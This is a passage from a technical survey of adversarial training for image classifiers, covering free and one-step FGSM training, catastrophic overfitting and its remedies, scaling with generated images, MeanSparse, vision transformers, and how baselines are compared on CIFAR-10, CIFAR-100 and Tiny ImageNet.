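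Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, obtained the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the image from the same backward pass. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Batch. Take a batch of training images and add the perturbations left over from the previous batch.
2. Gradients. Run one forward and one backward pass on the altered images, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to both the weights and the colour values.
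3. Two updates. Use the first gradient to move the weights downhill. Use the sign of the second to move each perturbation uphill by ε, then clip it to the budget.
4. Replay. Repeat lines 2 and 3 until the network has trained on this batch m times, then take the next batch.

The replays give each image several attack steps in a row, although the weights change between them. Shafahi's group divided the number of passes through the training set by m to keep the number of weight updates constant, so with m = 8, about 200 passes become 25.

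They trained a WideResNet-32-10 with ε = 8/255. Accuracies are in percent and times in minutes:

| Training | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 PGD-20 | Time | CIFAR-100 natural | CIFAR-100 PGD-20 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01 | 0.00 | 780 | 78.84 | 0.00 | 811 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45 | 33.92 | 816 | 69.20 | 15.37 | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96 | 46.82 | 785 | 62.13 | 25.88 | 780 |
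| Free, m = 10 | 83.94 | 46.31 | 785 | 59.27 | 25.15 | 776 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25 | 45.84 | 5,418 | 59.87 | 22.76 | 5,157 |

With m = 8, free training took about as long as ordinary training and a seventh as long as PGD-7 training. On CIFAR-100, it was three points more robust than PGD-7 training. Robust overfitting may explain part of that difference, because PGD-7 training made many more separate passes over the training images.

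On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 reached 36.3% accuracy under PGD-100 with PGD-2 training and 31.8% with free training. Free training took less than a third of the time.

### One FGSM step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training worked mainly because the leftover perturbation gave each attack a non-zero starting point. They therefore went back to FGSM, which had failed as a training attack in 2017, and added a random start:

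1. Draw a change for every colour value uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at that point and take one signed step of size α.
3. Clip the total change to the budget and train on the resulting image.

This takes two backward passes per update. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested it with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts. The rows marked "original" are the designers' own accuracies, for wider networks under weaker attacks:

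| Training | Natural (%) | PGD (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original | 87.30 | 45.80 | 4,966 |
| PGD-7, fast schedule | 82.46 | 50.69 | 69 |
| Free, m = 8, original | 85.96 | 46.33 | 785 |
| Free, m = 8, fast schedule | 78.38 | 46.18 | 21 |
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12 |
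| FGSM, random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12 |

The fast schedule raises the learning rate from zero to a maximum and lowers it back to zero within a few dozen epochs, and it uses 16-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic. Together with the smaller network, it cut training time with PGD-7 from more than three days to 69 minutes. Replacing PGD-7 with FGSM cut the time further to 12 minutes but lowered accuracy under PGD by 4.6 points. Most of the speed-up therefore came from the schedule and the smaller network, which also make PGD-AT faster.

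Wong and colleagues' best-known result is a network that reached 45% accuracy under PGD after six minutes of training. PGD-7 and free training with the same schedule each needed about 17 minutes to match it.

To check that the robustness was real, they also trained small MNIST networks and used a formal verification method to compute the exact robust accuracy. At ε = 0.1, robust accuracy was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

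AutoAttack later lowered the CIFAR-10 scores of both methods. Shafahi's network fell from a reported 46.19% to 41.47%, and Wong's from 46.06% to 43.21%. Mądry's network scored 44.04% in the same tests, so the two methods were 2.6 and 0.8 points behind it. Pang's group measured 48.5% for a well-tuned PGD-AT baseline on a ResNet-18, about five points above Wong's network of similar size.

### Robustness that disappears within an epoch

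Two of the FGSM networks in the table have good natural accuracy but no robustness. Wong and colleagues found that such networks are often reasonably robust at first, then lose their robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs while still resisting FGSM. They called this catastrophic overfitting.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Chao Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with no remedy for catastrophic overfitting. Validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. He repeated the training, saving the weights more often, and found that most of the drop happened within 75 batches. In another set of measurements, taken 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while natural accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

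Weak tests can miss the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, although the network failed against ten steps. The collapse is also hard to notice during training, because the loss on FGSM images stays low.

### A curved loss and a long step

When the loss is far from linear within the budget, FGSM can overshoot a peak, as in the earlier example with two colour values. Suppose an attacker can change only one value, by d, and the loss is

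L(d) = 3 − ((d − 3)/3)²

At d = 0 the loss is 2 and the gradient is positive, so FGSM with a budget of 8 moves to d = 8. This step overshoots the peak loss of 3 at d = 3 and ends at a loss of only 0.22. PGD with steps of 2 stays near the peak and reaches a loss of 2.89. A network with this loss surface looks almost perfect on FGSM images but still fails against a smaller change. Training on the image at d = 8 does little to lower the peak.

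A larger budget makes this failure likelier. In the example, a step of size ε changes the loss by

0.667ε − 0.111ε²

The first term comes from the slope and the second from the curvature. Doubling ε doubles the first but quadruples the second. FGSM reaches the highest loss in the allowed interval with a budget of 2, but with any budget above 6 it ends at a lower loss than it started from.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) defines abnormal adversarial examples as training images whose loss falls during the attack step. Lin trained a network at 16/255 using FGSM with a random start, and it collapsed in the ninth epoch. Within 18 weight updates, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero and the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70. Leaving these examples out of training delayed the collapse but didn't prevent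 it.

Pan measured the same loss of linearity using the angle between the FGSM direction and the PGD direction. The cosine of this angle, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness disappeared.

Wong and colleagues attribute catastrophic overfitting to a lack of variety in the training images. FGSM from the original image changes almost every value by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network rarely trains on smaller changes. A step of 2ε from a random start has the same effect, because clipping moves every value to the edge of the budget. With a step of ε from a random start, about half the values stay inside the edge. Wong's group also found that successful PGD attacks used changes smaller than ε more often against a collapsed network than against a robust one.

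*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that a network learns to associate with a class. FGSM's perturbation can serve as such a pattern, as in label leaking. This explanation is compatible with the one based on curvature, because a network that relies on the pattern has a low loss at the end of the FGSM step but can have a high loss partway along it.

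### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy under the attack suddenly dropped. When they trained using FGSM without a random start, this gave a network with 38.9% accuracy under PGD, but its natural accuracy was only 71.1% because training had ended too soon.

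Gradient alignment tries to keep the loss close to linear. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, adds this penalty to the training loss:

1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

where η is a random change within the budget. The penalty is zero if both gradients point in the same direction. To reduce it, the algorithm has to differentiate the gradients themselves, which requires extra backward passes and uses up much of the time saved by the one-step attack.

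N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead uses stronger noise and leaves out the clipping. With noise of up to 2ε followed by a step of ε, a pixel value of 100 can end anywhere from 76 to 124 when ε = 8. The training images are therefore more varied, and their perturbations may exceed the budget, but the method needs no extra passes through the network. Its main drawback is lower natural accuracy, at least on CIFAR-10, where Zhao and colleagues reported 80.4% for N-FGSM and 83.7% for FGSM with an ordinary random start.

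Lin's method, abnormal adversarial examples regularisation (AAER), adds a penalty based on three quantities:

- the number of abnormal examples in the batch
- the average fall in their loss during the attack step
- the amount by which their logits change more than those of normal examples

The last quantity is set to zero if the logits of abnormal examples change less. AAER needs no additional attack or backward pass, and Lin says it adds negligible computation. He reports that it prevents the collapse at several perturbation budgets, including 16/255.

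Pan's algorithm checks validation accuracy under PGD-10 after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has fallen too far. To study the collapse, he gradually moved a network from the running average of its past weights to its collapsed weights. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along the way, but collapsed networks lost 69% to 77% of the averaged weights' accuracy under PGD-10. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to reverse the collapse.

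The reset fails for plain FGSM training because the average eventually loses its robustness too. Pan therefore combines it with two penalties on the difference between the network's outputs on original and altered images. Half of his CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. He reports accuracy under AutoAttack of 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the method beat a multi-step baseline by 0.25 points with about half the compute. Each update needs three forward passes, so the method is slower than plain FGSM training.

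### Smaller changes for images the network gets wrong

Zhao and colleagues studied which training images cause the collapse. They split each batch of 128 into four groups by the network's confidence in the correct class, and raised the budget of one group at a time from 8/255 to 16/255. Training stayed stable when they raised it for the most confident group but collapsed when they raised it for the least confident group, which was mostly misclassified images. Pan found a similar order in his own experiment, where images whose correct logit had only a small lead tended to lose robustness first.

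With 32 groups of four images, halving the budget of the least confident group raised natural accuracy by 1.1 points, accuracy under PGD by 0.5 and accuracy under C&W by 0.4. Zhao and colleagues argue that strongly perturbing images the network already misclassifies amplifies its errors, because it learns the pattern of the perturbation instead of the content of the image. In the MART experiments, robustness fell sharply when misclassified images stayed unperturbed. The two results need not conflict, since Zhao and colleagues halved the budget for far fewer images and still attacked them.

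Their method, distribution-aware dynamic guidance (DDG), makes three changes to one-step training:

- Budget. The eight or so least confident images in a batch get a budget near 4/255, the eight or so most confident get one near 12/255, and the rest keep 8/255.
- Labels. If the network misclassifies an altered image, DDG raises the target for the correct class and lowers it for the most probable wrong class.
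- Smoothness. A penalty limits how much the output changes during the attack step, with more weight on misclassified images and those with small budgets.

On CIFAR-10, DDG has a large lead under PGD that disappears under AutoAttack. The label change explains part of this lead. When Zhao and colleagues removed the label change, accuracy fell from 60.4% to 58.2% under PGD-10 but rose from 49.9% to 50.9% under C&W.

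On Tiny ImageNet, DDG had the highest PGD-10 accuracy of the methods compared, at 24.35%, with a natural accuracy of 43.44%. By the final epoch, PGD-10 accuracy had fallen to 23.64% and natural accuracy had risen to 44.83%. Robust overfitting was therefore mild, although accuracy fell slightly more under AutoAttack.

### Robustness lost at 8/255 and at larger budgets

Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each method at 8/255. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack in percent, first at the epoch with the highest accuracy under PGD-10 and then at the final epoch. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from earlier perturbations, and LAS-AWP combines AWP with a learned choice of attack settings:

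| Method | Attack steps | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 1 | 42.80 / 42.80 | 18.72 / 18.72 | 13.09 / 13.09 |
| Free | shared | 44.37 / 44.37 | 20.23 / 20.23 | 13.67 / 13.67 |
| GradAlign | 1 | 43.92 / 43.92 | 22.30 / 22.19 | 12.64 / 12.49 |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 44.54 / 44.54 | 22.81 / 22.81 | 12.71 / 12.71 |
| FGSM-PGI | 1 | 48.60 / 48.60 | 25.65 / 25.43 | 17.00 / 14.86 |
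| DDG | 1 | 48.08 / 48.06 | 26.54 / 26.79 | 16.85 / 15.94 |
| MART | 10 | 47.74 / 47.46 | 26.07 / 25.71 | 15.53 / 9.26 |
| LAS-AWP | 10 | 49.46 / 49.46 | 27.23 / 27.23 | 18.21 / 18.21 |

FGSM with a random start is five to nine points less robust than LAS-AWP, the best multi-step method in the table. At their best epochs, FGSM-PGI and DDG trail LAS-AWP by 0.7 to 1.6 points. They also match or beat the plain PGD-AT results of Wang's group on the same architecture (46.74% on CIFAR-10, 25.02% on CIFAR-100 and 17.07% on Tiny ImageNet), apart from small deficits on Tiny ImageNet. Both methods add penalties and softened labels that could also help PGD-AT, so these results don't show that one step is as good as ten.

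None of the one-step methods in the table collapsed at 8/255, not even FGSM with an ordinary random start. GradAlign and N-FGSM improved on it by one to two points on CIFAR-10 and about four on CIFAR-100, but were no better on Tiny ImageNet.

Zhao and colleagues say DDG takes about a tenth of the computation of the multi-step methods. By a count of passes, it is closer to a fifth, because a one-step update takes at least five units and ten-step PGD-AT takes 23.

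These losses do not stay small at larger budgets. At 16/255, FGSM with a random start lost almost all its robustness in Lin's experiment, so the choice of remedy matters far more there than at 8/255.

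## From 2019: extra data, generated images and larger networks

One-step attacks make adversarial training cheaper, but the most robust networks come from spending much more on it: more images, larger networks and longer training. The table follows the main steps on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with accuracies in percent:

| Year | Main change | Network | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Extra photographs with guessed labels | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69 | 59.53 |
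| 2021 | 100 million generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74 | 66.11 |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2023 | Changed architecture | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| 2024 | More generated images, better balance of data and network size | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| 2024 | An extra operation added to that network after training | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.63 | 75.28 |

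### Why robustness takes more images

A simple linear model shows why a dataset can be large enough for ordinary training but too small for robust training. Suppose each image has 10,000 values, and each value is +1 for cats or −1 for dogs, plus random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. A classifier can estimate its weights by reversing the sign of every value in the dog images and then averaging all the training images.

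With ten training images, each weight is 1 plus an error of typical size 3.2. On a new image, these errors mostly cancel across the 10,000 values, and the classifier's accuracy is about 99.9%. An attacker who can change every value by 0.5 moves each value against the sign of its weight, so the errors add up instead of cancelling, and accuracy falls to about 16%. With 100 training images, the typical error shrinks to 1, and accuracy under the same attack is about 99.8%.

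Not all the additional images need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves for a mixture of Gaussian distributions that unlabelled images can make robust learning almost as easy as ordinary learning. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labelled images. Adding unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points, over 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled ones. Labels matter less here because much of the network's task is to give the same answer throughout each ball, whatever that answer is.

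Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used about 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled CIFAR-10 images, used its predictions as labels for the extra images (pseudo-labels), and adversarially trained a WideResNet-28-10 on both sets. This network scored 59.53% under AutoAttack, compared with 56.17% for TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, which used a deeper network and no extra images.

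### A recipe with generated images

Suitable extra photographs are not always available, so researchers turned to images from diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing some at each step. By 2021, images from an early diffusion model, DDPM, had raised the CIFAR-10 record for training without outside photographs to 66.11%.

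Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced DDPM with a newer model, EDM, and kept almost the same training procedure. For CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. Generator. Use an EDM trained only on CIFAR-10's own training images. Give it a class and let it produce an image in 20 denoising steps. The class becomes the image's label.
2. Selection. For a set of one million images, generate five million and keep the fifth of each class that an ordinary classifier scores highest. Use larger sets without selection.
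3. Mixing. Fill each batch with 20% original and 80% generated images, or 30% and 70% if the generated set has only one million.
4. Attack. Take ten PGD steps of 2/255 within the budget of 8/255.
5. Loss. Compute the TRADES loss with β = 5 and a label smoothing of 0.1.
6. Update. Take a step of SGD with momentum and a weight decay of 0.0005.
7. Averaging. Multiply the running average of the weights by 0.995 and add 0.005 times the new weights.

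The largest run used 50 million generated images and lasted 2,000 epochs, each counted as 50,000 images regardless of the amount of generated data. It used each original photograph about 400 times and each generated image only once or twice. The network, a WideResNet-70-16 with SiLU activations, reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.25% on unaltered images. The best earlier network trained with outside photographs had reached 66.58% and 92.23%.

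### How good and how many

The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An Inception network turns the real and the generated images into lists of features, and the FID compares the mean m and covariance C of the two groups:

FID = ‖m_real − m_gen‖² + Tr(C_real + C_gen − 2(C_real C_gen)^(1/2))

Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A low FID means that the generated images resemble the real ones as a group. Wang and colleagues varied it by changing the number of denoising steps, then trained a WideResNet-28-10 on one million images of each quality. Accuracies are in percent:

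| Denoising steps | FID | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 88.92 | 57.78 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 90.96 | 62.81 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| 40 | 1.88 | 91.03 | 63.03 |

Even the worst images helped, since the same network reached only 54.37% without generated data. Most of the benefit comes from lowering the FID to about 2. Lowering it further adds only half a point, but this gain is probably real, because five runs of the 20-step version had a standard deviation of 0.12.

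An earlier group had trained a WideResNet-28-10 to 60.73% accuracy with one million DDPM images, which had an FID of 3.28. EDM images gave 63.96% with the same batch size and number of epochs. Better labels explain part of this difference. DDPM had generated images without a class, so a classifier had to label them afterwards. When Wang's group used EDM in the same way, accuracy dropped by 0.9 points.

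They also varied the number of images and kept the training time fixed at 400 epochs. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack in percent:

| Generated images | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 500,000 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | 64.51 |

With 500,000 generated images, robust overfitting disappeared and early stopping became unnecessary. Increasing the number of images from one million to 50 million raised accuracy by only about one percentage point at this training length. Larger sets help more when training lasts longer. With 20 million images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, doubling the number of epochs did not improve accuracy.

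Generated data also weakened the effect of the TRADES setting β. Raising β from 2 to 5 improved accuracy under AutoAttack from 62.32% to 63.35%, and higher values did not improve it further. None of five more elaborate data augmentations beat random crops and flips.

### A changed architecture

*Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposes three rules for designing robust convolutional networks. The resulting changes include a squeeze-and-excitation module, which rescales each channel according to its average over the whole image. Applying the rules raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 from 65.02% to 66.33% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.77% to 38.73% on CIFAR-100.

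When Peng's group trained the modified network on the 50 million EDM images, it reached 71.07%, only 0.38 points above the standard architecture. Switching from DDPM to EDM had raised the record by 4.6 points, so at this scale the data mattered far more than the details of the network.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

With a fixed amount of compute, there is a tradeoff between using a larger network and training on more images. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on each. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from three kinds of generator and had seven levels of quality, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. With rare exceptions, each image was used only once in training.

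They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on the test set. With simpler letters for the exponents, it reads

L = A/N^p + B(1 + FID)^t / D^q + E(1 + FID)^s

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. A, B, E, p, q, s and t are constants, which they estimated from the training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. Neither kind of growth reduces the third term, but better images do. The formula accurately predicted losses for two grades of data they had left out of the fit. It worked poorly for the worst images, so they also fitted a more complicated version, which led to similar conclusions.

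Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with 6 × N × D for a language model. The factor is so large because a convolution applies each weight at many places in the image, and because every image needs ten attack steps. For a fixed compute budget C, the lowest loss then comes from

N ∝ C^(q/(p+q)) and D ∝ C^(p/(p+q))

For good images, the exponents are about 0.48 and 0.52, so with ten times the compute, the network should be about 3.0 times as large and trained on 3.3 times as many images. For the worst images, another fitting method gave 0.73 and 0.27, which means a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many images. Extra images of poor quality add little, so it is better to use the compute for a larger network.

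By this rule, Wang's record network was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson's group used the same compute to train a WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. It reached 93.11% accuracy on unaltered images and 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points above the larger network's robust accuracy. It also needs less than a third as much computation to classify an image. A larger run, which trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples, set the record of 73.71%. Another network, trained without any of the original photographs, reached 71.7%.

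The formula also implies a maximum accuracy of about 90%, because the constant E remains even with an unlimited network and unlimited images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar limit for people, who also misclassify some attacked images. They estimate that a network would need about 10^30 operations to match human accuracy, which would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of the time.

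Both the ceiling and the required compute are uncertain. The record run took a little over 10^21 operations, so the estimate extrapolates across about nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes WideResNets and the same training method throughout.

### Compute without new data

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had found much smaller returns. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the loss, the size of the WideResNet, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether to add one million DDPM images. They then fitted a curve to the best accuracy under AutoAttack at each level of compute:

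accuracy = 50.86 × compute^0.01

With an exponent this small, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60% to about 61.4%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute.

Debenedetti's group never used more than one million generated images, so they put extra compute into larger networks, more attack steps and more passes over the same data. Bartoldson's group added new images as they increased compute. This probably explains much of the difference in results, because Debenedetti's group also found that accuracy improved faster with compute when they used generated images. Generated data made the choice of loss and weight averaging less important and network size more important.

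Their best network reached 60.14%. In one setup, they copied a published recipe for a WideResNet-70-16 with a reported accuracy of 63.58%, but their version reached only 59.92%. They had written the training code from scratch, and they could not find the cause after comparing it with the released code and rechecking the settings. They conclude that such recipes may depend on small details. Differences of a point or two between groups are therefore hard to interpret, because part of a record can come from an unidentified implementation detail.

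### MeanSparse: a change after training

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, raised the record without training a new network. They inserted an operation in front of every activation function of Bartoldson's WideResNet-94-16:

output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ κσ, and output = a otherwise

Here a is a value inside the network, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its channel over the training images. If a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and κ is 0.25, a value of 2.2 becomes 2, while 2.3 stays the same. Amini and colleagues argue that values near the mean carry little information because they are so common, but that an attacker can combine many small shifts in them to cause a wrong answer.

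Measuring the means and standard deviations requires one pass through the training set, which took under two minutes for the CIFAR-10 networks they timed. They then search for a κ that improves robustness without lowering natural accuracy much. On Peng's network, accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy rose from 73.87% without the operation to 74.74% at κ = 0.25, then fell to 72.37% at κ = 0.5. On Bartoldson's network, the operation raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered natural accuracy by 0.05 percentage points.

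The operation also masks gradients. Its output is constant inside the interval, so the gradient there is zero, as in a defence that rounds colour values. If a channel's values follow a bell curve, about 20% of them fall inside the interval when κ = 0.25. Most gradients remain nonzero, which is presumably why the network meets RobustBench's conditions.

Amini and colleagues acknowledge the masking and say that it can explain the improvement against white-box attacks. In the method's favour, they report that robustness also improved against black-box attacks, which masked gradients cannot affect. An adaptive attack that accounted for the operations' positions, means and standard deviations lowered robust accuracy slightly, but it stayed well above the original network's.

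These tests support a real gain, but the method's designers ran them, and several defences in earlier sections had passed their designers' adaptive attacks before others broke them. The gain under AutoAttack is only 1.6 points, so a slightly stronger attack could remove much of it. Until others have attacked the modified network, 73.71% is the safer figure for the CIFAR-10 record.

### Vision transformers

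All the record networks above are WideResNets. A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts an image into patches and uses attention to compute how much each patch should use information from each of the others. ViTs usually need large datasets, and earlier attempts to make them robust on CIFAR had not matched WideResNets.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained ViTs on Wang's 50 million EDM images. The ViTs divide images into patches of 2 by 2 pixels, so a CIFAR image has 256 patches. After 1,000 epochs on original photographs alone, the smaller model, ViT-B/2, had 56.9% accuracy under PGD-40 and 77.2% on unaltered images. With 90% generated images in the training mix, it reached 73.8% and 94.4%.

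The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with Wang's network, which used the same generated images. Accuracies are in percent:

| Network | Weights (millions) | Epochs | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

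The larger transformer leads the WideResNet by 1.5 points when both are trained equally long. Training the transformer five times as long widens the lead to 4.3 points, but Wu and colleagues did not give a WideResNet-70-16 the same extra training. They did rule out the optimiser as an explanation. Their transformers needed a different one, Lion, but switching a WideResNet-28-10 to Lion raised its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

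The best ViT scores 1.3 points above Bartoldson's network and 0.3 below the version with MeanSparse. Its natural accuracy is about two points higher than theirs. It was trained on fewer and lower-quality generated images than Bartoldson's group used, so combining the two approaches might raise the score further.

### CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet

The CIFAR-100 record followed the same path at a lower level. The accuracies are again for 8/255, in percent:

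| Main change | Network | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra images (2020) | WideResNet-70-16 | 60.86 | 30.03 |
| 1 million DDPM images (2021) | WideResNet-70-16 | 63.56 | 34.64 |
| Outside photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 69.15 | 36.88 |
| 50 million EDM images (2023) | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22 | 42.67 |
| The same network with MeanSparse (2024) | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.17 | 44.78 |
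| 50 million EDM images (2025) | ViT-L/2 | 82.45 | 44.07 |

On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues beat the record set with DDPM images by eight points, compared with 4.6 on CIFAR-10. The generators had improved more on CIFAR-100, where FID fell from 5.58 to 2.09, and new images could help more because the dataset has only 500 photographs per class. The transformer is slightly less robust than the network with MeanSparse, but its accuracy on unaltered images is seven percentage points higher.

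On Tiny ImageNet, the benefit depends on what the generator learned from. All four networks below are WideResNet-28-10s. Wang's group trained the two that use EDM images, and Gowal and colleagues had trained the other two in 2021:

| Source of one million generated images | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.56 | 21.56 |
| EDM trained on Tiny ImageNet | 53.62 | 23.40 |
| DDPM trained on ImageNet | 60.95 | 26.66 |
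| EDM trained on ImageNet | 65.19 | 31.30 |

A generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet added 1.8 points of robust accuracy, while one million generated images had added nine points on CIFAR-10. The large gain on Tiny ImageNet came from a generator trained on the full ImageNet, which contains many more photographs of the same 200 classes. The 31.30% result therefore reflects outside data, even though the classifier never trained on those photographs directly, and is not comparable with results from Tiny ImageNet alone.

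### Scores since 2024

In July 2026, Bunzel found no network on RobustBench newer than 2024. The MeanSparse networks still led both CIFAR tracks at 8/255, with 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 44.78% on CIFAR-100. The transformers from 2025 are not listed but would rank near the top of both tracks. Wu's group measured the transformers' scores itself with AutoAttack, and other recent papers may report higher figures that the leaderboard's maintainers have not checked.

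Recent work also uses diffusion models for more than generating images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains a classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model and reports consistent improvements across datasets and training settings.

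## How defences are compared on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet

The highest-scoring networks train on tens of millions of generated images, which takes too much computation to repeat for every new idea. Most researchers test a new training method on smaller networks with the original photographs, and compare it with known methods such as PGD-AT and TRADES.

### The usual experiment

Three papers from 2026 show how similar these experiments have become. Wang and colleagues tested the method from *Robust Alignment*, and Zhao and colleagues tested their one-step method, DDG. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues tested a small module that rescales values inside the network.

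All three groups used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with a budget of 8/255. They trained with SGD, a momentum of 0.9, batches of 128 images, a weight decay of 0.0005 and an initial learning rate of 0.1, which they divided by ten at two points during training. They all report natural accuracy and accuracy under PGD, the C&W margin loss and AutoAttack. Other settings differ:

| Setting | Wang and colleagues | Gonçalves and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
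|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-10 | ResNet-18, WideResNet-34-10 | ResNet-18 |
| Attack steps in training | 10 | 10 | 1 (10 for two baselines) |
| Epochs | 110 | 100 | 110 |
| Learning rate drops | epochs 100 and 105 | epochs 75 and 90 | epochs 100 and 105 |
| PGD tests | 10 and 100 steps | 20 and 100 steps | 10, 20 and 50 steps |
| Checkpoint tested | highest PGD-10 accuracy | not stated | highest PGD-10 accuracy, and final |
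| Training runs averaged | 3 | not stated | not stated |

Some papers depart further from this pattern. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) uses the same datasets and the same two networks as Wang's group, but trains for 200 epochs with a weight decay of 0.00002, 1/25 of the value Wang's group used. Pang's group found that weight decay can change robust accuracy more than a new loss does.

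Attacks with the same name can use different step sizes. Gonçalves and colleagues used PGD-20 with steps of 0.8/255, which add up to 16/255 over 20 steps, just enough to cross the allowed interval. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses PGD-20 with steps of 2/255, which add up to 40/255.

### One baseline, several scores

These differences show up in the scores of methods that several groups trained. The table gives natural accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, for ResNet-18. The figures from Zhao's group are for the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy:

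| Dataset | Training | Wang and colleagues | Gonçalves and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 82.92 / 46.74 | 85.04 / 44.28 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 77.93 / 46.70 | 81.92 / 45.88 | 82.03 / 47.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 56.56 / 25.02 | 59.26 / 21.26 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 49.83 / 25.00 | 57.92 / 22.19 | 54.51 / 26.07 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD-AT | 46.32 / 17.07 | 50.33 / 16.42 | – |
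| Tiny ImageNet | MART | 39.70 / 17.18 | 48.05 / 16.92 | 38.41 / 15.53 |

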